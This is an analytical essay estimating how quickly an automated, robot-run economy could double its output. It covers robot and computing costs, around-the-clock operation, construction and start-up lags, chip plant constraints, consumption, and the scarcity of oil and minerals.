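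The world has no outside suppliers, so the closed-economy assumption fits it exactly, but American recipes may not be representative of it. China is the largest manufacturer but isn't among the 18 countries in Binder's check. *Part 3* suggests that developing countries, which use more labour and less capital, might have higher maximum growth rates, but Binder found no tables detailed enough to test this.

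## Replacing the workers and running around the clock

The growth rate of 0.61 a year for US industry is based on the assumptions that labour is free and that plants keep their present hours. An automated economy would have to build robots and computers to do the workers' jobs, which would slow growth, but its machines could run all night, which would speed growth up. On Binder's central figures, the longer hours matter more. Growth falls to 0.56 a year when the cost of robots and computers is included, then rises to 0.79 if plants also run day and night.

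### How quickly a robot earns its price

Published calculations value a robot's work at the wage of the people it replaces. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes a humanoid body costing $30,000 and a wage of $30 an hour. A robot that works nearly all of the 8,760 hours in a year does about $260,000 worth of work, so it pays for itself in six weeks.

Forethought starts from a yearly wage of $40,000. It multiplies this by three because a robot works day and night, and by two because AI would direct it as well as the most productive workers direct themselves. That gives $240,000 a year, which pays for a $100,000 robot in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also assumes a $100,000 robot, which replaces a $50,000 job, works five times the hours and costs $25,000 a year in electricity, computing and upkeep. It pays for itself in just over five months.

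The three estimates of a year's work are close, so nearly all of the gap between six weeks and five months comes from the robot's price. If Binder's robot cost $100,000, it would need four and a half months.

Forethought considers five months too short for two reasons. A fast-growing robot industry would have to pay for new factories, as described earlier for the car industry, and it would have to build them very quickly. A new factory takes one or two years to build. If robots doubled every five months, builders would have to finish factories in weeks, perhaps fifty times as fast, and Forethought expects the extra cost to be very large. Both problems shrink at a doubling time of around two years, so Forethought lengthens its estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management might then halve the cost of a robot, which would bring the estimate back to about a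 year or less.

### What humanoids cost and do today

Small humanoids are already cheap. Binder cites a price of around $13,500 for the child-sized G1, sold by the Chinese company Unitree, and a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-size Optimus. Humanoids that do paid warehouse work cost far more. Digit, made by the US company Agility Robotics, costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, according to The Robot Report.

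Customers can also lease a Digit. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) puts the lease at about $51 an hour for one 40-hour-a-week shift, or $17 for two ten-hour shifts six days a week. Agility compares this with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, so the lease saves money only if the robot works more than about 68 hours a week.

Under the purchase terms, a Digit working two long shifts a day would pay for itself in 17 months. Its 6,240 hours a year would be worth $190,000 at the worker's rate, leaving $154,000 after the yearly fee. On a single shift it would take eight years to pay for itself, but Agility expects a Digit to last only five.

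These calculations assume that a Digit does as much work in an hour as a person, though Rojas notes that Agility hasn't released figures for how many boxes the robot moves. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, cites a JPMorgan estimate that it takes about two humanoids to match one human worker. At half a person's output, even a Digit working two long shifts would need 3.7 years.

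The record of reliability is short. Agility's Digit robots have logged a little over 65,000 hours at customers' sites in nearly three years, about what seven or eight robots would log by running non-stop for a year. Sacra's *Agility Robotics* says a Digit can do two or three hours of heavy work before it has to recharge. In Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand are working. Most of the others went to entertainment.

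Binder's six-week payback therefore applies to a future robot that factories make in the same volumes as today's cars and that AI controls as well as a person could.

### Why industry doubles more slowly than robots pay back

A robot can do $30 worth of work an hour only if it has an excavator to drive or a furnace to tend. Once every machine has an operator, extra robots add little until factories have built more machines and buildings. Robots would be a small part of the total stock of robots, machines and buildings.

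In Part 1 of the series, one $30,000 robot replaces about four workers who earn $70,000 each, so replacing each dollar of yearly wages for physical work takes about 10 cents' worth of robot. Computers add 5 cents for each dollar of wages, physical or not. If wages make up half of US manufacturing's $2.6 trillion of value added, replacing all that labour would take at most $0.2 trillion of robots and computers, less than 4 per cent of the sector's existing capital. This would lengthen manufacturing's payback time of 2.1 years by about four weeks.

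The effect is somewhat larger in the input-output calculation because it also includes the suppliers' workers and the upkeep of the new equipment. Growth falls from 0.61 to 0.56 a year, and the economy's payback time rises from 1.64 to 1.79 years. If robots and computers cost ten times as much, the increase in payback time is also roughly ten times as large, bringing it to 3 years, and growth falls to 0.33 a year.

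Binder writes that a tenfold cost increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly". That is hard to reconcile with the figures, since the increase cuts growth by two-fifths and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. A tenfold increase is also plausible. A $220,000 Digit that worked 6,240 hours a year and matched a person's output would replace three workers, so it would cost about one dollar for each dollar of annual wages it replaced. That is ten times Binder's central assumption, and it would be twenty times if the robot produced half as much as a person.

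### Cheaper machines than humanoids

Factories might need few humanoids. In *Toward deep automation*, the engineer Eric Drexler calls them needlessly costly, clumsy and slow for mass production, where simpler machines already make most of the movements. Drexler's example is a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A line of 1,000 devices, each making one motion, can do the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much per dollar of equipment as the robots do.

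On these figures the line costs as much as ten robots. If a robot takes five seconds per motion, ten robots make about 63,000 units a year. Ignoring design costs, the line is therefore cheaper for anything needed in larger numbers. That easily includes screws, bearings and robot joints, but not giant casting presses or steel furnaces.

Drexler accepts that building specialised machinery takes human-like adaptability, but considers such tasks unimportant because they are infrequent. That is true of today's economy, but in the fastest-growing mix of industries, construction and machinery make up more than a third of output, and much of that work is assembling things made in small numbers. Drexler expects AI to design machines for easy assembly, which would reduce the problem.

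Binder agrees that humanoids are probably not the best way to automate most work and uses them as a cautious assumption. Cheaper automation could raise growth only a little, because even with free labour, growth would be no more than 0.61 a year at present hours.

### How much computing a job takes

Replacing a worker, on a factory floor or in an office, also requires a computer to do the thinking. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that a quadrillion operations a second would plausibly match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 quadrillion. It costs $275,000, or about $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling and power supply.

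People work about 2,000 hours a year, so one worker's job takes 0.23 quadrillion operations a second when averaged over the year. A server running around the clock can therefore replace about 130 workers, at $3,300 per worker. If each worker costs $70,000 a year, the server pays for itself in 17 days, though Binder's text gives about a week.

Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If it extends two orders of magnitude either side of the central estimate, the cost per worker could be anything from $33 to $330,000. The low end would hardly change the growth rate, since computing is already cheap in the central case. At the high end, computers would be a hundred times as expensive. If they account for half of the 0.15 years that replacing labour adds to the payback time, this would add more than seven years, and the economy would take over six years to double.

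Binder treats the central figure as a loose upper bound, because AI built for one task can need far less computing than a brain. The cost of a given AI ability also falls quickly, so even if the first systems able to do human work cost as much as people, Binder expects them to cost a fraction of that within a year.

The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) uses the same brain estimate and finds that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. Running non-stop, they would work as many hours as about 44 million people, roughly a quarter of the US workforce. The installed capacity has doubled about every ten months.

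### Running plants for more hours

Binder calculates growth for four levels of utilization. The cost columns show growth rates a year.

| Level | How plants run | Free labour | Central robot and computer costs | Ten times those costs | Doubling time at central costs, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| Full production | Present shifts, no idle machines | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
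| Emergency | Day and night, with stops for upkeep | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| 168 hours a week | Without ever stopping | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The first three levels come mainly from the US Census Bureau's Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity. Manufacturers report how much they produce, how much they could produce under normal conditions, and how much they could produce in an emergency with no limit on hours. They also report their weekly operating hours, from which Binder derives the fourth level. If a plant could make twice as much with the same equipment, the model halves the capital needed per unit of output. It leaves the materials needed per unit unchanged, because running a steel plant for longer hours doesn't change how much ore each tonne of steel requires.

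Moving from full production to emergency production raises growth by only 10%, while eliminating all remaining downtime raises it by another 60%. The second increase is calculated from the hours available, and no manufacturer has said its plant could achieve it. The survey leaves out mines, power stations and building sites, so Binder uses other official figures for them. Power stations already run about 140 hours a week, so they have little to gain. Building sites work 40, so in principle their equipment could run more than four times as long.

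Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two highest levels, with a doubling time of roughly 7 to 10.5 months. Robots could service machines and change tools faster than human crews, and engineers could design factories to run continuously. But furnaces and motors would still need to cool, and cutting tools would still wear out.

Forethought judged that day-and-night running would outweigh the cost of robots. In the table, this holds at central costs, where the rate of 0.79 is well above the free-labour rate of 0.61. At ten times those costs, emergency running gives only 0.46, and even plants that never stopped would barely exceed the free-labour rate.

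### Whether busier machines wear out sooner

BEA estimates depreciation from the age at which firms retire their equipment, so Binder's main figures assume that a lathe loses the same value each year whether it runs for one shift or three. Suppose a lathe on one shift yields 50 per cent of its value a year and loses 15 per cent to wear. Growth is then 35 per cent a year, and the doubling time is two years. On three shifts the yield is 150 per cent. If wear stays at 15 per cent, the doubling time is 6.2 months. If wear also triples, the lathe wears out sooner but produces just as much over its life, and the doubling time is 7.9 months.

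For the whole economy, the difference is even smaller. Binder finds that if depreciation rose in proportion to output, growth would be 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency levels and 9 points lower at 168 hours a week. With free labour, the doubling time would be less than two weeks longer in either case.

The truth probably lies between the two assumptions. Moving parts wear with use, while buildings and pipelines mostly weather and corrode with time. Also, much of the depreciation in the accounts is obsolescence, which would not occur if technology did not change.

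### Growth models without a labour shortage

Economists have studied the same situation with much simpler equations. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek review, machines can do everything workers do, and output is

Y = AK + BL,

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers and B what each worker produces. A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The workforce is fixed, so as machines accumulate, nearly all output comes from AK. The growth rate then follows from the same yield formula as before, with A as the yield. The model shows that growth would be exponential, but its speed depends on A, which has to come from data such as Binder's tables.

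In a second version, based on work by the economist Robin Hanson, firms invest in either equipment for people to use or robots that replace people, whichever earns more. If equipment earns a third of income, a robot that can do one person's job is the better investment once it costs less than twice as much as the equipment that person uses. With $200,000 of equipment per worker, the limit is $400,000. This limit rises as equipment accumulates and wages go up, so firms would eventually build even expensive robots, provided someone knows how to make robots that can do all the work.

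Hanson expects much faster growth than Binder does. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argues that as machines take over one human task after another, the tasks that still need people become more valuable for a long time. But if many of the remaining tasks are about equally hard to automate, a small further advance lets machines take over most work at once. Hanson estimates that being able to manufacture workers as needed could easily double or quadruple growth. Computing also gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and heavier use would speed up its improvement.

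The article predicts that the world economy would then double in a week to a month. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only two past transitions, the shifts to farming and to industry, which each made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. Applying those factors to the article's figure of 15 years for the present doubling time gives a longer range, three weeks to three months.

Cheaper computing also matters less in Binder's calculation than in Hanson's argument. Once labour is nearly free, steelworks, machinery and buildings limit how fast growth can be, and making workers even cheaper doesn't raise that limit. Doubling times of weeks would require better ways of making physical equipment.

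### Tasks that people still have to do

The main objection to all these estimates is that machines may never do every task. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

A model by Aghion and colleagues, which Trammell and Korinek also review, gives the same number. Measure machines by how many workers each could replace. While there are fewer than 19 such machines per person, people can move to the tasks machines can't do, and each new machine adds as much as another worker would. At 19 machines per person, everyone is doing the remaining human tasks and output is 20 times what people alone could produce. The room for growth shrinks quickly if more tasks stay human:

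| Tasks left to people | Growth before labour runs short | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| 1 in 20 | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 1 in 5 | 5-fold | 2.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 2-fold | 1 |

Output then depends on how well extra automated work can make up for a shortage of human work. If it can't at all, output stops growing at 20 times its starting level. If it can to a moderate degree (an elasticity of substitution of one half), ten times as many machines raise output about sevenfold, and output can never exceed 400 times its starting level.

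Binder expects that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by the time production had grown twentyfold, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year. In their slides, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks have historically been automated each year. They obtained this figure with an AI research tool and call it "heroic". At that pace, people would still be doing more than nine-tenths of the leftover tasks when labour ran short. In the same model, output would then grow by only 2 to 4 per cent a year. Binder's reply therefore depends on the additional assumption that AI would automate the hardest tasks far faster than past technology automated easier ones, which is plausible for AI that can do research.

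Binder's claim that many human jobs don't matter for this purpose is better supported, because an economy can multiply its steelworks without automating babysitters or lawyers. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can make more machines unaided while consumer services still need people. If machines contribute a third of the value of those services and industry grows at 0.56 a year, the services grow at about 0.19 a year, doubling every 3.7 years, without slowing industry.

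The human tasks that could hold industry back are those inside factories, mines and building sites. Minevich describes one that is common today, in which a robot needs an engineer every time its surroundings change. If one engineer can look after twenty robots, a country can run only twenty robots for every person able to do the job, and training the rest of the workforce to do it would take years.

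## Adding construction, delivery and start-up time

The estimates so far assume that a new machine starts work as soon as it is built. In practice, someone has to deliver it and put up a building for it, and the finished plant may run below its full rate for months. The lag is the delay between committing materials to new capacity and that capacity starting to produce. With plausible lags, Binder's growth rate for an automated US economy running day and night falls from 0.79 a year to between about 0.6 and 0.7, and the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to between 12 and 14 months.

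### The delay formula

Let r now stand for the yearly yield after wear, so that without a lag the capital stock K grows at the rate r. With a lag of L years, the equipment that starts work today is what the stock produced L years ago:

dK/dt = r × K(t − L).

If the stock grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller at that time by a factor of e^(−gL). Dividing both sides by K gives

g = r × e^(−gL).

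Since g appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by repeated guessing. Suppose r is 0.8 a year and L is half a year. Putting 0.8 in for g on the right gives 0.54. Putting in 0.54 gives 0.61, and after a few more rounds the answer settles at about 0.59. The stock then doubles in 14 months, compared with 10.4 months with no lag.

*An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (Mercure, 2013) derives an equivalent equation from the mathematics of populations. In that model, firms spend part of their sales income on new production lines, which start producing after a lag, much as children grow up before having children. When the lag is short compared with the payback time, the doubling time is about 0.69 times the sum of the two, so each extra month of lag adds about three weeks. In the example, the payback time is 1.25 years and the lag is half a year, so this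 approximation gives a doubling time of 14.6 months, close to the exact answer.

### Why lags matter more when growth is fast

If r doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, g rises only from 0.59 to 0.98, so making machines twice as productive cuts the doubling time from 14 months to 8.5 rather than halving it to 7. The table gives doubling times in months for other combinations.

| Yearly yield after wear (r) | No lag | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
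|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 10.4 | 12.3 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
| 160 per cent | 5.2 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| 320 per cent | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| 640 per cent | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.7 |

If the stock doubles once during the lag, the equipment starting work today came from a stock half the present size, so growth is half what it would be without the lag. If the stock doubles twice during the lag, growth is a quarter of what it would be without the lag. With a six-month lag, an economy can double every six months only if its machines are productive enough to double it every three months without a lag. To double every three months despite the same lag, it would need machines productive enough to double it about every three weeks without one.

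Better machines therefore bring smaller and smaller gains unless construction speeds up too. With a 12-month lag, raising the yield eightfold cuts the doubling time only to a third.

### How much of the building time counts

The lag in the formula is an average over all the materials in a project, and it is usually much shorter than the project. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a factory that takes six months to build. The lag before the factory opens is six months for the first materials and almost zero for the last, so the average is about three months.

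This assumes spending is spread evenly over the project. If the expensive machines arrive last, the average wait is shorter. The rule also slightly understates the cost of long projects. For a two-year project in an economy growing at 0.6 a year, using a one-year average lag implies that the capital is 82 per cent more expensive, while adding up each month's spending separately gives a figure of 93 per cent.

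Testing and adjustment after construction count in full, because by then the whole plant is waiting. If output then climbs steadily from zero to its full rate, the plant loses half of what it could have made during the climb. A better estimate of the lag is therefore

L = (building time)/2 + testing time + (ramp-up time)/2.

A factory that takes a year to build, two months to test and six months to reach full output has a lag of 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 months, counting half the building time and half the time to reach full output.

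### Results for the whole economy

Part 1 divides capital into structures and everything else, and gives each group its own lag. The table shows the resulting annual growth rates for an economy that runs at emergency levels and pays Binder's central costs for robots and computers.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
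| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Even with the longest lags in the table, the doubling time is 18 months. The lags for structures and equipment matter about equally, because each makes up roughly half the capital in the fastest-growing mix of industries. The simple formula, using the average of the two lags and an r of 0.79, comes within 0.03 of every figure in the table, so the result doesn't depend much on the details of the 400-industry model.

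According to Part 1, most factories take one to two years to build, which means structure lags of six months to a year before any testing. Binder expects robot crews working day and night to cut building times to between three and six months. With a structure lag of three months and an equipment lag of five weeks, the economy would double in just under a year.

Lags would slow growth more in an economy whose plants never stopped. Binder's rate for that case is 1.26 a year without lags. By the simple formula, an average lag of 0.3 years lowers that rate by a quarter, to 0.95, but lowers the rate of 0.79 by only about a sixth.

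Part 3 of the series replaces the two lags with separate ones for each industry and arrives at 0.68 a year. It distinguishes the time needed to make a piece of equipment from the start-up lag, which is the time the buyer needs to get it running. Nineteen industries have a start-up lag, mostly in metals, mining, chemicals, chips and power.

Part 3 also counts the time materials spend in production. It allows three days for steel, a week for aluminium or cement, and one to three weeks for most manufactured goods, plus shipping. These times add up along the supply chain. If metal passes through five plants, with two weeks in each and a week's transport between them, the metal entering the first plant takes 14 weeks to become a finished product. The average delay is nearer seven weeks, because each plant adds some of the value and the value added later is delayed less.

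### How long real factories take

Part 1 puts the best current building time for a large plant at about six months, citing Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which it says took 168 days. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* reported that these were working days, which come to nearly eight months at five a week. The Project Management Institute's *Most Influential Projects 2020* also counts 168 working days, from permitting to the final electrical work.

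Other accounts use different start or end points. Tesla's report for the third quarter of 2019, covered in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shanghai* (2019), gave ten months to build the plant and have it ready for production. The first customers received their cars 357 days after construction began, according to Wccftech's *Tesla has Commenced Model 3 Deliveries From its Shanghai Gigafactory*. A battery plant that Tesla later built nearby made its first product nine months after work started, according to *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*, from the local authority, Lin-gang Special Area.

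Tesla's Shanghai factory was an unusually favourable case. Fortune's *How Elon Musk Built a Tesla Factory in China* (2020) notes that local authorities helped with approvals and cheap loans, and that Tesla's battery plant in Nevada took twice as long to start producing.

Reaching full output took much longer than building the plant. According to ClubAlfa's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory hits 4 million but the pace is changing*, the first million cars took over 30 months and the second million took 387 days. If the plant had run at the later pace from the beginning, it would have reached a million about 17 months sooner. A slow start doesn't explain the whole difference, because Tesla also enlarged the plant and the pandemic closed it for a time in early 2020.

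If a third of the lost time, about six months, was ramp-up, then adding half of the ten-month build and the two months between completion and the first deliveries gives a lag of 13 months. That is over four times the three months implied by a six-month build. If all capital had to wait that long, Binder's growth rate would fall to 0.47 a year under the simple formula, and the doubling time would rise to nearly 18 months. This is still consistent with Binder's broader claim that an economy with construction delays would double in well under two years. Later copies of a plant should also start faster than the first, since engineers will already have found many of the faults.

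### Order queues and building times

Delivery times for equipment seem much longer than building times. Standard machinery arrives within weeks, but specialised machines can take more than a year. Buyers of large power transformers wait several years, although Part 3 estimates that making one takes about three months. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant, gives a delivery time of 12 to 18 months for the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Assembling one takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation.

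Most of the difference is time spent in a queue. Suppose a transformer factory finishes 100 units a month, each unit takes three months to make, and 2,700 orders are waiting. A new customer would wait 27 months in the queue and three more while the factory makes the transformer. If the factory doubled in size, the wait in the queue would fall to 13.5 months, but the transformer would still take three months to make.

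Only the three months belong in the delay formula. While an order waits in the queue, it ties up no copper or steel, and the factory is making transformers for other customers. Part 3 leaves queues out because they form when capacity falls behind demand, whereas in balanced growth every industry expands at the same pace as its customers.

Queues would still matter early on, because an automated economy would start with today's shortage of transformer factories. Part 2 finds that even without queues, building lags would lengthen the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about four.

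A queue can also hold up growth if a buyer orders too late. If a finished $1 billion factory waits six months for a transformer, the whole investment sits idle for that time. Large buyers avoid this by planning ahead. In remarks quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, the head of the chipmaker TSMC said that cloud companies had begun arranging their power supply five or six years earlier and now saw chips as the bottleneck.

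### Steps that extra labour can't hurry

Some steps take the same time however many robots are available. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength. The heat-resistant lining of a new furnace has to dry and warm up slowly, or steam will crack it. New equipment may need weeks or months of test runs, because some faults appear only with time. The silicon wafer for an advanced chip goes through thousands of production steps over about 90 days.

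Part 3 assumes that automation would eliminate the time spent on permits and bring physical work close to the fastest speed anyone has achieved. For example, it cuts start-up times to about a third but leaves the curing time of concrete products unchanged.

At one doubling a year, these limits slow growth only slightly. A month of curing adds about three weeks to the doubling time if it delays all capital, and about ten days if it delays only structures. Builders can avoid part of the wait by casting concrete sections in a factory while crews prepare the site. But in an economy that would otherwise double every month, a one-month lag on all capital would stretch the doubling time to nearly seven weeks.

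### Would chip plants set the pace?

One reader of Part 1 objected that chipmaking is so complex and has such long lead times that it might hold back everything else regardless of spending, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. The Samsung engineer's post gives reasons to take this seriously. An advanced chip plant takes two to four years to build, and leading companies have needed another one or two years to bring defects under control. The engineer guesses that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, even with humanoid robots, would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity only from 14 per cent a year to 17 or 18 over the next two or three years. At that rate, capacity would still take more than four years to double. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that chip production probably has the longest lag of the processes by which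 AI could speed up its own improvement.

Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chipmaking is a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more plants in advance could make up for long lead times. If chip plants have an average lag of two years and the economy grows at 0.6 a year, it must hold e^(0.6 × 2) = 3.3 times as much chip-plant capital, finished and unfinished, as it would without the lag. If that capital would otherwise be 1 per cent of the total, growth slows by only about 2 per cent. At a growth rate of 1.2 a year, however, the multiple is 11 and the slowdown is no longer small. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* supports the claim about capital, estimating that $200 billion of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 required about $6 billion of yearly depreciation on TSMC's plants, though much of that revenue pays for chip design and profit. Binder's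 reply also relies on the brain-based estimate of computing needs, and Binder had not studied chipmaking in detail. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the engineer's forecast covers the next few years, starting from today's plants and suppliers, while Binder's calculation describes an economy that has already built enough chip plants to keep up. Chips could therefore delay the first doublings considerably without much changing the pace of later ones.

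## Allowing for consumption, scarcer resources and today's mix of industry

An automated economy would grow more slowly because people would consume part of its output, mines would have to work poorer ore, and for the first few years there would be too few metalworks, machine builders and power stations. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts growth at 0.59 a year for plants that run day and night, after lags and a rough allowance for scarcer resources. Allowing for consumption as well lowers the estimate to 0.32 a year and raises the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.2. For plants that never stop, it lowers growth from 0.95 to 0.57 a year and raises the doubling time from nine months to 1.2 years.

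### How much people would consume

Part 1 uses a Ramsey model to choose the share of output that people consume. In this standard economic model, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time. The split depends on the discount rate, ρ, which is how much less the planner values the same benefit a year later, and on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling everyone's consumption halves the value of one more meal or car if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

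The planner invests until a unit of output is worth the same whether people consume it now or invest it and consume the proceeds later. If λ is the maximum growth rate, invested output grows at the rate λ. Meanwhile the value of each unit of consumption falls at the rate ρ + ηg, where g is the economy's actual growth rate. Setting the two equal gives

g = (λ − ρ)/η.

The published rates fit a discount rate of 10 per cent and an η of 1.5. With these values, the formula gives 0.33 for λ = 0.59, which matches the published 0.32 apart from rounding. The planner reinvests about 54 per cent of what is left after replacing worn-out equipment.

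The result depends heavily on η. Estimates run from about 1 to 2, and a 2018 survey of more than 200 economists by Drupp and colleagues found a mean of 1.35. An η of 1 would give growth of 0.49 a year and a doubling time of 1.4 years, while an η of 2 would give 0.25 and 2.8 years. The discount rate matters as much. It would be higher if people thought a war or other catastrophe might soon destroy their savings, because they would want to consume more now. With η at 1.5, a discount rate of 30 per cent cuts growth to 0.19 a year and lengthens the doubling time to 3.6 years.

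Binder also gives a simpler example, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. This implies a doubling time of ten months if all output were reinvested, so the example seems to leave out lags and scarcer resources. If growth with full reinvestment were 0.59 a year instead, reinvesting half would mean doubling every 28 months.

Rival countries and companies may not behave as a single planner would. Binder calls reinvesting only half "arguably conservative", because whoever controls the machines would have to reinvest most of their output to keep up with competitors. Average reinvestment could rise even if no owner changed the share they reinvest. Suppose half of all capital belongs to owners who reinvest everything, so that their capital grows at 0.59 a year, and the other half to owners who reinvest half, so that theirs grows at 0.295. After five years the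 first group owns 81 per cent of the capital, and the whole economy is growing at about 0.54 a year.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, gives another reason to expect more saving. AI capital shifts income towards the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income than other people do.

Competition raises reinvestment less if it is military. A country that fears its rivals will eventually want drones and shells, which, like restaurant meals, don't add to the next year's output. An arms race would raise reinvestment only while both sides expected to have time to build factories before weapons.

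People also would not soon run out of things to want. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At a growth rate of 0.32 a year, output would take about seven years to grow tenfold.

### Poorer ore and deeper wells

Miners take the best deposits first, so a larger economy needs more digging and drilling equipment for each tonne of metal or barrel of oil. Part 1 tests how much this slows growth by multiplying the capital that mining industries need per unit of output and recalculating the maximum growth rate. The starting rate is 0.79 a year, which assumes that plants run day and night and that there are no lags or consumption.

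| Industry | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Other minerals | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| All of them together | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Oil and gas account for most of the combined effect because they use far more capital than the rest of mining. Even a tenfold rise in the capital needed for copper and similar metals would lower the growth rate by only 0.02 a year.

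The actual multipliers would depend on the metal. The amount of rock a mine must process per tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's grade, the share of metal in it. Iron ore is 30 to 65 per cent iron, so the worst ore requires only about twice as much rock as the best. If the economy were ten times its present size, iron mining would need at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne, according to the estimate in Part 1.

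Copper ore is much less concentrated. Its average grade has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today, so a tonne of copper now takes about 200 tonnes of ore. Nearly all of the 800 million tonnes of copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would require mining about as much again. By then, the ore grade would be 0.37 per cent, and miners would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne of copper as today. In an economy five times today's size, the grade would be 0.25 per cent and miners would need twice as much capital per tonne as today. At ten times today's size, the grade would be 0.15 per cent and they would need 3.3 times as much.

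The energy needed to extract copper would jump once the ore's copper content fell to about 0.1 per cent. In richer ore, copper forms separate mineral grains that a plant can float or sift out of the crushed rock. In poorer rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary minerals, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

An economy ten times the size of today's, with equipment built the same way, would need another 7,200 million tonnes of copper, but estimates of total resources, including undiscovered deposits, are only 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes. Builders would have to switch to aluminium, which makes up 8 per cent of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound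 with it are about 1.3 times as large.

Scarcer copper and iron ores slow growth only slightly. Tripling the capital needed to produce copper and the metals grouped with it lowers growth by roughly 0.004 a year. Raising the capital needed for the iron group to 1.5 times its current level lowers growth by about the same amount, because a fast-growing economy uses so much steel. Part 1 estimates the loss from all minerals at about 0.02 a year and describes even that as too high, since manufacturers could use less of whatever became expensive.

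Some rare metals are harder to replace. Dysprosium helps the magnets in electric motors keep working at high temperatures, so robots would need a lot of it. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, and getting enough could mean mining 50 to 100 times its weight in unwanted metals. Ferrite magnets, the best-known substitute, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. In an economy ten times today's size, dysprosium might need seven times as much mining capital per tonne. This barely affects the growth rate because the industry is tiny, but, as with advanced chips, there could be a shortage that doesn't show up in the input-output table.

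### Why oil is the real shortage

Oil is used up when it is burned, whereas copper stays in use after it is mined. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover about 1,500 billion more with current technology. Part 1 estimates that about 500 billion of the barrels used so far went into building the present capital stock, for example as fuel for construction machinery. Building a second stock of the same size would take 700 to 1,000 billion, including the oil that transport and chemical plants use in the meantime. Expanding the stock to five times its present size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, about twice what is left. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, the stock would reach that size in less than three years.

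The estimate of 500 billion barrels is probably too high. It counts the roughly one third of all oil ever used that went into investment, but many of the machines and buildings that oil helped make no longer exist. If only half of it went into capital still in service, an economy five times as large as today's would need roughly the amount of oil that remains, and the shortage would come about one doubling later. Pumping oil quickly enough would also be difficult. The world now produces about 36 billion barrels a year, so using 700 billion during a doubling of 1.2 years would take 16 times that output.

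Other fossil fuels would last longer. The world has used only 16 per cent of its recoverable natural gas, and gas would not become scarce until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. There is enough coal in the ground that its supply would not limit the growth considered here, and chemical plants can turn it into liquid fuel. But burning so much of either would do enormous damage to the climate, and to avoid that, the economy would have to run on electricity from other sources.

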